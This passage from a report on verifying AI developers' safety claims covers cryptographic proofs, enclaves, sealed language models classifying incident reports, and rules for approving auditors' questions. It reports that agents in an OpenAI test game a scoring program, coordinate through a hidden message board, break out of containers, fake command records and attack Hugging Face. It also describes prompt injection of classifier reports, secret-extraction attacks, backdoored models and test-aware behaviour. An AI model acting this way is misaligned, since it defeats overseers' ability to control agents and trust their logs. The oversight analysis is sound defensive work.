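FlashProve is also limited to models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses a small part of the network. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic tested it on Meta's openly available model and has announced no plans to build it into Claude.

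A more basic problem is that both systems prove results about a whole-number copy of the model. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5 chose a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time, and scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on a standard exam. Ticong reports that none of the 192 replies FlashProve's team took from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. If D proved its test results with the whole-number copy and sold the original, the custodian would have tested a similar model rather than the product itself. A small loss of accuracy might not matter much for exam questions, but nobody has shown that the conversion preserves refusals equally well.

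D could avoid this by selling the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests with 32 simultaneous requests, that version generated text at 79% of the speed of a conventional 8-bit version but took 2.7 times as long to start replying.

The custodian also has to check which part of an answer the proof covers. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after a given text. It can check every token of a reply against a looser standard, with no measurable loss of speed. Solberg points out that even this check accepts a reply that someone has cut short. D could therefore remove the harmful second half of an answer. *Sable* also proves that the model stopped where its rules required.

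With a zero-knowledge proof, unlike with an enclave, D sees the custodian's questions, because D has to run the model on them. The custodian could send the questions only after D has committed to its weights, so that D can't train that model on them. D could still train its next model on them, so the custodian would need new questions for each model.

Enclaves also slow a large model by only a few percent, while FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary software. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography, and enclaves for parties willing to trust the hardware. An enclave hosted by someone other than D is the better choice for the custodian's secret questions. A proof is more useful for a result that the public or a court may want to check years later.

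### Whether customers get the model that passed

A test result, whether from an enclave or a proof, applies only to the weights that were tested. D could pass the March test with a cautious model and sell a different one in April. Some sellers misdescribe their models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and found replies inconsistent with the models they claimed to offer.

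South and colleagues link the test result to a later reply by including the fingerprint in the proof of each, so a customer can check that the two match. D can send the reply at once and the proof later, which keeps the service fast. To save money, D could produce a proof only when someone challenges a reply. Random challenges work like the inspector's spot checks, and the same formula gives the chance of catching D.

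Schnabl and colleagues propose a method that uses enclaves and needs less computation. The enclave that serves customers downloads the signed audit result and loads only weights whose fingerprint matches the audited model's. It signs each reply together with the customer's question and the audit score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer could show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

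In either scheme, D should record the model's fingerprint in a public log, so that it can't give one fingerprint to the custodian and another to customers. The custodian also needs a rule for updates, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Without one, D would have to repeat the whole test after every minor correction, or could describe a major change as a minor one.

A model's replies depend on its weights and also on the hidden instructions, settings and filters that developers add, any of which could make the model safer or more dangerous than it was in the test. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that includes hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token. The design works with ordinary floating-point software, so the developer can serve its normal model. However, the first version leaves out separate programs that screen requests and replies.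 These programs matter a great deal for many safety claims, and D would have to commit to them separately.

Song shortens proving by checking random pieces of the computation. At the default setting, a developer can skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass every time. Song chose this threshold to catch a developer that swaps the whole model or compresses all of it. It would not catch one that altered only the most dangerous replies, or a few words in each. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proving time increases roughly in proportion. Both sample counts are much higher than in the inspector's spot checks because a developer that makes its own proofs can keep retrying until it gets a sample that misses its changes, and Song accounts for 2^64 attempts.

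The method is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet finished the argument that the fastest version is zero-knowledge.

### Recomputing a sample of replies

A checker can skip the proof and rerun the model on some of the customers' questions, allowing for small differences as it would when rerunning training.

*DiFR* (2025) describes two such checks. Token-DiFR repeats the run with the same random numbers and compares the chosen tokens. It reliably detects a wrongly configured model using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the result applies to the whole batch, not to each reply. Activation-DiFR also compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal signals, which the provider has to save. It can detect small changes using a single token.

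Other checks look only at the replies or judge requests one at a time. Their error rates vary widely.

| Check | What it detected | Honest cases wrongly flagged | Altered cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | A different model | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | A different model | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| IMMACULATE, per request | A different model | At most 0.001% | Under 60% |
| IMMACULATE, per request | A compressed model | At most 0.001% | Up to 98.7% |

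*Real Money, Fake Models* measured the first two. Model equality testing compares a service's answers with answers from the genuine weights. In other tests, reported in *From Models to Services* (2026), this method detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using about ten answers per question.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) has the lowest rate of false alarms, so repeating its check can make up for misses. If D compressed its model for every customer and the check caught only 1.3% of requests, about 230 independent checks would give a 95% chance of catching D. If D substituted a completely different model, six checks would be enough. The false-alarm rate is an estimate from a statistical model, because the experiments covered only thousands of requests.

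False alarms matter when a custodian might accuse a company in public. If the custodian tested each of the five developers once a month with LLMmap, it would expect about two false accusations a year even if all of them were honest. It should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to demand a proof or an inspection.

The larger obstacle is access. Song notes that recomputing a reply takes the weights, the full text the model received and the random numbers it used, none of which a customer of a closed model has. *From Models to Services* adds that without the genuine weights, outsiders can only compare a service with its own earlier answers, which shows whether the service has changed. The custodian could make this comparison by saving the answers from D's March test, if D agrees to release them, and asking the same questions later through ordinary customer accounts. It shouldn't use an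 account that D recognises, because D could route that account's questions to the tested model.

A stronger arrangement would combine recomputation with tools from earlier in the process. D adds every reply to its committed log, and the custodian draws a random sample. An enclave holding the tested weights then recomputes those replies and reports only how many fail to match. D could still leave some replies out of the log, so the custodian should also check that replies to its own anonymous accounts appear in it.

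### Claims that a proof can and cannot support

D can prove a claim if it can write the claim as a program that runs on committed data and returns a definite answer, but many important safety claims don't fit that form.

| Claim | Can D prove it? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model with this fingerprint failed 24 of these 400 questions, according to this grading program | Yes | Whether the questions and the grading are any good |
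| This reply came from the model that took the test | Yes, for short texts | Replies that nobody checks |
| Training on this dataset produced these weights | Only for small models so far | Whether someone tampered with the data |
| The model refused 99% of these 10,000 harmful requests | Yes, at a high cost | Requests that aren't on the list |
| The test was a good one | No | |
| The safeguards are adequate | No | |
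| The model has no dangerous abilities | No | |

Some proofs concern how a developer built its system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a proof that a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, followed a fairness rule during training. The proof discloses neither the tree nor the data. Such a proof requires people to agree on a definition of fairness that a program can test.

"The safeguards are adequate" is harder to convert. D could replace it with the claim about 10,000 harmful requests, but someone would have to decide that those requests resemble what real attackers would try, and that a 1% failure rate is acceptable. If the failures were all instructions for making a biological weapon, a 99% success rate would not be reassuring. A proof also cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a better-designed question might bring it out. The model might also recognise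 the test and behave more cautiously than it does with customers, in which case the score would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

D can also mislead by choosing which true results to publish. It could test 20 versions of a model in private and publish a proof for the one with the best score. To prevent this, the custodian should require D to name the version it intends to sell before seeing the questions, and to publish the result whatever the score.

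## Letting a language model read reports that no person sees

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a program can test, and secret sharing needs numbers or lists in an agreed format, but incident reports are prose. Suppose the five developers write a page on each of their 63 incidents, and the custodian wants to publish the causes. In one incident, a practice page failed to load and the agent carried on with the live site. In another, a missing firewall rule let a training exercise reach a stranger's server. Both may have the same cause, a test environment with a route to the real world, but the two reports share hardly any words. A sum or list comparison would not group them, so someone has to read them and judge what they mean.

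A custodian's employee who read the reports would learn the developers' secrets and could not forget them. A language model could read the reports instead, in a system that erases them afterwards and releases only a table.

### The cost with cryptography alone

In principle, servers holding secret shares of the reports could run the model together without any of them seeing the text. In September 2026, Duddu and He gathered published measurements of how much time and data transfer this takes. One system based on secure multiparty computation takes about five minutes to produce a single token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and another takes about eight. A third system, which computes directly on encrypted data, takes around ten minutes on a graphics chip for one pass of a much smaller model over 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Two others sent about 60 and 285 gigabytes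 between the parties.

At five minutes per token, a 100-token summary of one report would take more than eight hours, and summaries of all 63 would take about 22 days. A one-word label would be quicker to produce, but the model would still have to process the report, and the computation for one of its main operations grows with the square of the text's length. For now, the custodian has to let the model process readable text inside an enclave, which slows the model by only a few percent.

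### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, argue that a language model can serve as the neutral go-between that parties who distrust each other would otherwise need. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the allowed inputs and outputs. In the simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer. The model receives each person's wealth as a whole number and may answer only "first" or "second".

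In another example, closer to the custodian's work, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely, but the company doesn't want to show the regulator its systems. Both approve a prompt, and the model examines the company's code and database and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, both sides find out.

The proposal requires that the model keep no memory of what it reads, that information flow only along fixed routes the parties can verify, and that the model be capable of the task and free of hidden biases. Shumailov and colleagues describe an ideal version in which the model is built into a chip's circuits. The parties check the chip against its blueprints with X-rays, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to clear its memory. A practical version would use enclaves, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that the protected graphics chips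 of the time had no mechanism to guarantee an empty memory, so operators might have to cut the power between jobs.

The model has an advantage over a human evaluator because it lacks memory, but the guarantee is weaker than cryptography's. Human language is imprecise, so nobody can prove that a model does exactly what the prompt's writer intended.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a model on a task with a definite answer. They drew 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, gave each point one of three colours, and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether any two connected points had the same colour. It answered correctly only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. It did better at writing a program to do the check. Newer models are much stronger, but the custodian should still use the model to judge what a report means and ordinary code to do the counting.

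### A working version and what it leaked

Duddu and He built the first full system of this kind. One model reads the private text and answers questions about it. To make this model resist attacks, they searched for the small change to its internal signals that would make it most likely to reveal a secret, then trained it to keep the secret despite that change. A second model checks every answer for leaks and rewrites any it flags. The enclave signs statements that tie the answer to the exact models, prompt and inputs. The reading model pads its answers to a fixed length, because an observer could otherwise learn something from how long it took to respond.

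The system was tested on three tasks. In the first, one party holds a document and others ask questions about it. In the second, several parties each hold a set of documents and learn only which subjects appear in every set. In the third, people query a private database without the machine's operator finding out which records they need. To hide this, the model goes through every record in the same order each time. An observer guessed the relevant record correctly 63% of the time with ordinary search and 5% of the time with the full scan, but the full scan becomes too slow above about 100,000 records.

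The attackers used prompts found by automated search and prompts containing dozens of examples in which a model gives secrets away. They also asked the model to describe, spell out or encode a secret instead of stating it. The table shows how often answers revealed a secret, word for word or paraphrased, across three models and all three tasks.

| Type of question | Ordinary model in an enclave | After training against attacks | With the checking model as well |
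|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–21% | 2–14% | 0–4% |
| Designed to extract secrets | 49–100% | 4–23% | 0–4% |
| Asking for secrets indirectly | 15–100% | 10–89% | 1–5% |

An enclave alone therefore does not protect against a model that leaks information in its answers. Training alone is also unreliable, and for one model it raised leakage from indirect questions to the database from 67% to 89%. The checking model helped most in such cases, but it missed up to a quarter of the leaks in the task with shared subjects.

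The last column is probably too optimistic for two reasons. Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to check the answers and to judge afterwards whether an answer had leaked a secret in other words, so the model could miss the same rewording both times. They also counted only the secrets that an automatic tool had marked in advance, which were names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, and they acknowledge that this makes their figures a lower bound. A developer cares more about secrets such as how its agent plans its work or which safeguard failed, and a sentence about either may contain nothing that the tool would mark.

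The protection usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Duddu and He scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones, and the full system scored 0.62 to 0.80. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, it scored at most 0.03 below the unprotected model, and in the ninth the score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The unprotected scores were modest too. On the task closest to the custodian's, finding the subjects that several parties share, the unprotected models scored only 0.64 to 0.69. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters so that everything would fit on one graphics chip, and larger ones would presumably do better.

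The reading model answered a question about a document in 2 to 3 seconds. Checking the answer took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a flagged answer took 29.4 more. Signing the statements added less than 0.2%.

### Clio, which groups conversations

Companies already use language models to analyse conversations that their staff do not read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies the use of its Claude models.

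1. **Summarising.** A model writes down what the user wanted from each conversation and leaves out private details. In one public example, a user asks for a caption to a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The summary mentions only a social media caption about digital marketing for small businesses.
2. **Grouping.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It places a set of centres among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
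3. **Dropping small groups.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum.
4. **Describing.** A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description. The caption request ends up under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
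5. **Checking.** Another model reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.
6. **Sorting.** Clio arranges thousands of groups under broader headings for analysts to explore.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. They tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 known subjects, and it assigned 94% of them to the right subject. On a second set about 18 disturbing subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness with such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the subjects. A custodian's incident reports would resemble the second set more than the first.

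"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" reports finding no private information in the descriptions that Clio produced from 5,000 real conversations. But the paper offers no formal privacy guarantee and acknowledges that the safeguards might fail together. Three of the four safeguards rely on a model following instructions about what to leave out.

For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, as well as people reselling access to Claude. It also ran Clio to look for unforeseen dangers after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and to find gaps in its other safety software, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Researchers later applied Clio to more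 than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude.

### Urania, which adds noise

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *Urania* that Clio's privacy depends on how a particular model responds to its instructions, and a later model might respond differently. Their system, developed at Google, uses differential privacy instead. It summarises and groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it chooses the groups' centres, so that no single conversation has much influence on them. It also adds noise to each group's size before discarding the small groups. A model then chooses up to five keywords, from a fixed list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Finally, a model describes the group from those keywords alone.

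This last step prevents leakage through paraphrase. The model that writes the description has not seen any conversations, so its text cannot reveal more about them than the noisy keywords already do, even if the model misbehaves.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They compared it with a simplified Clio that they wrote because Anthropic had not published the original's code. Each epsilon in the table is the total for all the steps, including the choice of keywords. A smaller epsilon gives more protection.

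| Total epsilon | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Urania needed an epsilon above 14 to find even half of the topics, and at that level the privacy protection may no longer be meaningful. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, so someone who has hundreds gets much less protection. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping leaves out certain kinds of conversation but could not tell which. That would worry a custodian, because serious incidents are rare and might be among the first left out.

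A language model that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time. But when it scored the descriptions separately out of 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so even the preferred descriptions were generally poor.

Clio's 94% is the share of conversations filed under the right subject, while Urania's 72% is the share of topics on which two systems agree, so the figures are not comparable. Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to work out whether a particular conversation was in the data, and Urania resisted the attack better than the simplified Clio. Urania also has a mathematical privacy guarantee, which Clio lacks.

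Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its Nano Banana image generator to do, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). *SHIP* (2026) includes Urania among the five differentially private methods it compares.

OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) took a simpler approach. Automated classifiers sorted the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and of a random comparison group, into set categories. No person reviewed the conversations, but the researchers used account identifiers to link the heavy users' results to their survey answers. OpenAI could therefore still connect a named category of behaviour to an individual account. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies the same kind of classification to public conversations, for example by sorting messages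 according to whether they concern work.

### Sixty-three reports in, one table out

Clio's method would not work on the five developers' reports, because at most one group could meet the minimum size of 50. Classification into fixed categories suits a small collection better.

The developers and the custodian would first agree on a list of causes. Each developer would then send its reports, encrypted, to an enclave run by a host with no stake in the result. A model with public weights would read one report at a time, choose one cause for each, and clear its memory before the next. An ordinary program would count the choices, and the enclave would publish the table of counts and delete everything else. At the speeds Duddu and He measured, the reading and checking would take about 12 minutes, though pages longer than their test documents would need more time.

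| Cause | Count inside the enclave | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the limits of its task | 19 | Over 25% |
| The agent looked for a way round an error or barrier | 16 | Over 25% |
| A test environment was connected to real systems | 11 | 10–25% |
| The agent had more permissions than it needed | 9 | 10–25% |
| An outsider planted instructions | 3 | Under 10% |
| Unclear | 5 | Under 10% |

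The custodian publishes ranges to guard against subtraction, but D supplied 41 of the 63 reports, so competitors will suspect that the top causes are mostly D's. The custodian could leave out any cause that fewer than three developers reported, much as Clio requires a minimum number of accounts.

The same arrangement could make spot checks on a developer's committed log more effective. Inspecting 150 random sessions out of a million would almost certainly miss D's 37 hidden incidents. Suppose a model read every session first and flagged suspicious ones. If it flagged all 37 incidents and wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms. Inspectors who drew their 150 sessions from the flagged ones would have a better than 99% chance of finding a hidden incident, or about 94% if the model had flagged only half of the incidents. At the prices in Clio's paper,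 reading a million sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $25,000. This method would not find incidents that D kept out of the log.

### When the model gives something away

The model could leak a secret through its wording even if it never copies a sentence from a report. For example, the sentence "A browser agent for insurance claims ignored a spending limit" contains no names, but everyone in the industry might know which developer sells such an agent.

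Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers is the best way to limit leaks. A choice among six causes reveals less than three bits of information about a report, and the published ranges reveal even less. If an answer must be free text, Duddu and He's checking model reduces the risk but does not remove it. At their worst leakage rate of 5%, about three of 63 answers would leak information.

A fixed list of causes can't include one that nobody thought of. New kinds of failure would collect in the "Unclear" row, and they may be the ones the public most needs to know about. When that row grows, the model could propose a new category, and the developers could check the wording before the custodian adds it.

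### When a developer writes for the model

D knows that a model will read its reports, so it could hide an instruction in one, such as "classify this incident as unclear". It could also use software to try thousands of phrasings until it found one that reliably produced a harmless label. Public weights make this easier, because D can practise on its own copy. Shumailov and colleagues point out that fully verifying the system requires an open model, which also lets attackers prepare in private.

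The classifier prompts in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* include an instruction not to follow any instructions in the transcript. This defense is sensible but weak, because it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Duddu and He's training may not help much either, because it teaches a model to keep secrets, and they did not test whether it resists text designed to produce a wrong label.

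The custodian would do better to approve several models from different makers and let a public lottery choose one after the developers have committed to their reports. D would then need wording that fooled all of them. Having the model read each report separately also stops D from influencing how the model labels D's competitors. Duddu and He's task with shared subjects lacks this protection because the model reads all the parties' documents together.

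D might also describe a serious incident in mild language. This requires no software trick and might fool a human reader too, although a person could call D and ask questions. The committed report would at least be evidence against D if the facts came out later.

### When the labels are wrong

If the model is as accurate as Clio was on disturbing subjects, it will mislabel about 10 of the 63 reports. The errors may not cancel out, because a model that tends to confuse two causes will confuse them every quarter. Nobody outside the enclave can reread the reports to check for such errors.

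Several checks are possible without letting the custodian read the reports. The custodian could write a few hundred invented reports with known causes, as Anthropic did with its artificial conversations, and publish the model's error rate for each cause alongside the table. The enclave could also run a second model and report how often the two disagree, though both models can make the same mistakes. Each developer could privately receive the labels for its own reports and object to any that seem wrong. D would have little reason to object to a label that made it look good, so the custodian should count the objections from each side of the argument carefully and not treat silence as agreement.

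People should probably read some reports anyway. Anthropic's staff compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were omissions in long conversations that covered several topics, and agents' transcripts are often long. The custodian could have an inspector read ten randomly chosen reports at the developers' offices.

### When the model belongs to a competitor

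In Clio, Anthropic's model reads conversations with Anthropic's customers. If the custodian used Claude to read reports from OpenAI and Google, one objection from those companies would be that Anthropic might obtain the text. Running the model in an enclave on someone else's premises addresses this objection, subject to the general limits of enclave security.

The other objection is that the model might favour its maker, perhaps because training biased it towards Anthropic's products. The custodian can test for this by submitting the same invented report several times with different company names and comparing the labels. The custodian can also remove company names from the real reports before the model reads them, but the model might still recognise a product from its description.

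An open model from a company outside the group of five would reduce the motive for favouritism, and all the developers could examine it. A closed model from one of the five would be harder to accept. Its fingerprint would show the other developers that the same file ran every quarter, but they could not check the model for a backdoor, such as a planted phrase that makes it rate a serious incident as minor. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model for backdoors before the parties rely on it, but only the competitor's own staff could do that thoroughly.

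## Who approves the questions, and what a custodian that cannot look will miss

A sealed language model can turn 63 incident reports into a table because the developers and the custodian agreed beforehand on the model, the prompt and the list of causes. The other tools also depend on prior agreement. Secret-sharing servers add the figures everyone has agreed to add, an enclave runs the program the developers have checked, and a zero-knowledge proof covers one stated claim. Whoever approves the questions therefore controls what the custodian can find out. If nobody thinks to ask about a danger, the custodian won't learn of it, even if the evidence is in the developers' logs.

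### How a question gets approved

OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes the basic procedure. An outside researcher proposes a question, the owner of the data approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

With five developers, the rules need more detail. Suppose the custodian wants to know how many of the quarter's incidents involved an agent using a password it had found. It writes a program, tests it on mock logs and sends it to all five. Each developer reads the code, confirms that it outputs a single number, and signs the program's fingerprint. The enclave will not run a program that lacks the required signatures.

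If all five have to sign, D can block any question alone, but if four signatures are enough, it needs an ally to do so. The developers might accept a four-signature rule if they could object only on grounds of confidentiality. D could object that an answer would expose its methods, but not that the answer would make D look bad. Someone outside the group, such as a university panel, would have to settle disputes about which kind of objection D was making.

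When D reviews a program for approval, it also learns what the custodian is looking for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have reason to hide their methods as well as their test questions, because a developer that knows how its model will be measured can build the model to suit the measure. After reading a program that searches for stolen passwords, D could change how it records sessions that involve them. The custodian should therefore show D the program only after D has committed to its logs for the quarter, though D would still be forewarned for the next one.

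The custodian needs limits too, because it could reconstruct the data from a series of harmless-looking questions. Suppose only D sells an agent for insurance claims, and the custodian asks about "developers with insurance customers". It already knows that each count is between 0 and 63. It asks whether the total for this group is at least 32 (yes), 48 (no), 40 (yes), 44 (no), 42 (no) and 41 (yes). From these six answers, it learns that D's count is 41. A program with no limit on the length of its output could return the reports themselves. The rules should limit the total information that leaves the enclave, since leakage from repeated questions adds up just as epsilon does.

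A public log would let outsiders see how the custodian and the developers use these powers. For each proposed program, it could show the fingerprint, which developers signed, which refused and why. The custodian could use the same kind of append-only log as Certificate Transparency, and the enclave could require a receipt from the log before running a program. Refusals need to be in the log because a list of completed questions would not show that D had blocked ten others. If D knew that the public would see it refuse a question about stolen passwords, it might be less willing to refuse. The custodian could delay publishing the text of sensitive questions.

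### When a veto shapes the findings

Suppose the custodian proposes ten questions and D blocks the three with embarrassing answers. The seven published answers are true, and an enclave's attestation or a proof can confirm that the agreed program produced them. The public still gets too favourable a picture of D, and the cryptography may make that picture more convincing.

Evaluators who work directly with developers already face similar controls. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results. METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between July 21 and August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could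 redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) attributes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies to the lack of uniform rules. More than 100 researchers and practitioners proposed such rules in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose their access and the terms of their work, and to receive no payment that depends on what they find.

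OpenAI has since agreed to somewhat better terms with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. When a question is blocked, a custodian could likewise publish the refusal and explain what the public cannot learn as a result.

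A law could take the decision about which questions to approve away from developers. Beers and Toner give the example of the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which American social media companies would have to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The foundation would have much less reason than a company to reject questions that could embarrass the company.

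### The Christchurch Call

The Dailymotion pilot shows how approval works with a willing company. It was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of more than 120 governments, online services and civil society groups. The coalition formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, to tackle the effects of extremist content online. In 2022 it launched a project to help independent researchers study companies' algorithms, and OpenMined ran the first trials in 2023 with Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn. Beers and Toner say this was the first use of an integrated privacy-preserving tool for outside research on social media platforms.

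Dailymotion's data linked details of each video, such as its title and tags, to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Researchers could therefore ask what kinds of video the algorithm favoured, but probably not how its recommendations changed for one viewer over a month. They chose to ask about highly suggestive videos, and after Dailymotion approved the question, they got the reassuring result described earlier.

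That is a useful finding, but it does not answer the question about extremist content that brought the coalition together. Beers and Toner do not mention any refused questions or explain why the researchers chose this one. The company may have had nothing to do with the choice, and a public log of proposals and refusals would have shown whether it did.

The arrangement also avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. This is a considerable advantage for a custodian that knows exactly what it wants to ask.

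OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes its work with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, on a way for outsiders to query a private set of training data. Bucknall and colleagues think that queries can show whether a dataset contains a particular item, which helps in copyright cases. But they doubt that queries are enough to search for harmful material when the evaluator doesn't know in advance what to look for.

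### What METR found by reading

Much safety work is exploratory in this sense. The best recent example is the investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but while looking for ways to cheat, some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They came to believe that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the string, and they set out to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that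 effort.

The investigators received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The table compares some of their findings with what a custodian would have learned from the tools in the example, which count incidents and sort them into six categories by cause.

| METR's finding | What the custodian's agreed figures would have shown |
|---|---|
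| About 700 agents joined the attack | One incident or 700, depending on the definition |
| About 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files | Nothing, unless someone had thought to count messages between isolated agents |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers | At most, "looked for a way round an error or barrier" |
| Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group | Nothing |
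| About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands | Nothing |

The custodian would have learned that something serious had happened. From the yes-or-no question in the earlier example, it could also have learned that an agent had broken into an outside computer system. But the list of causes has no row for agents organising one another, which was probably the most important discovery.

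METR could produce many of its own figures only after someone had studied the material. To count faked commands, for example, the investigators first had to know that agents were faking them. They also misunderstood some of what they read. At first they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

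The choice of data mattered too. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The larger set, which arrived on the last visit, covered agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. METR says the wider data substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report significantly. If the two sides had approved a program before the first visit, it would have run on the narrower set.

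The faked commands would also undermine a committed log. Some agents broke out of the containers meant to confine them and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST". If D had honestly committed to such a transcript within the hour, its fingerprint would have matched even though the record was false. The faking that METR found was small in scale and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that it could have missed subtler cases.

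Approval would also have slowed the investigators down. At the pace of the 2024 enclave rehearsal, 100 follow-up questions would have taken about 45 hours, or more than five working days.

METR's experience also gives some support to sealed reading, because people could not have read everything themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. But one of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless description. A second said the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

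The investigators found these errors because they could look at the original records. That is a reason to let inspectors read some of what the custodian's sealed model reads.

OpenAI limited the questions in this investigation too. The two sides agreed on seven, one of which OpenAI had requested, and OpenAI set the dates as June 26 to July 13. These limits left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI gave reasons for the dates, but METR could not check all of them. Within those limits, the investigators could follow up whatever they noticed. One of the seven questions was whether the agents had taken steps to conceal their actions. A custodian with approval for a broad question like this and a body of data is much more likely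 to find something unexpected than one that needs approval for every calculation.

### The case for deeper access

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should be able to choose their methods, change the scope of an audit as problems emerge, examine training processes and interview staff. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it considers the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also suggests a method similar to the custodian's tools, in which an AI system could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share with auditors directly.

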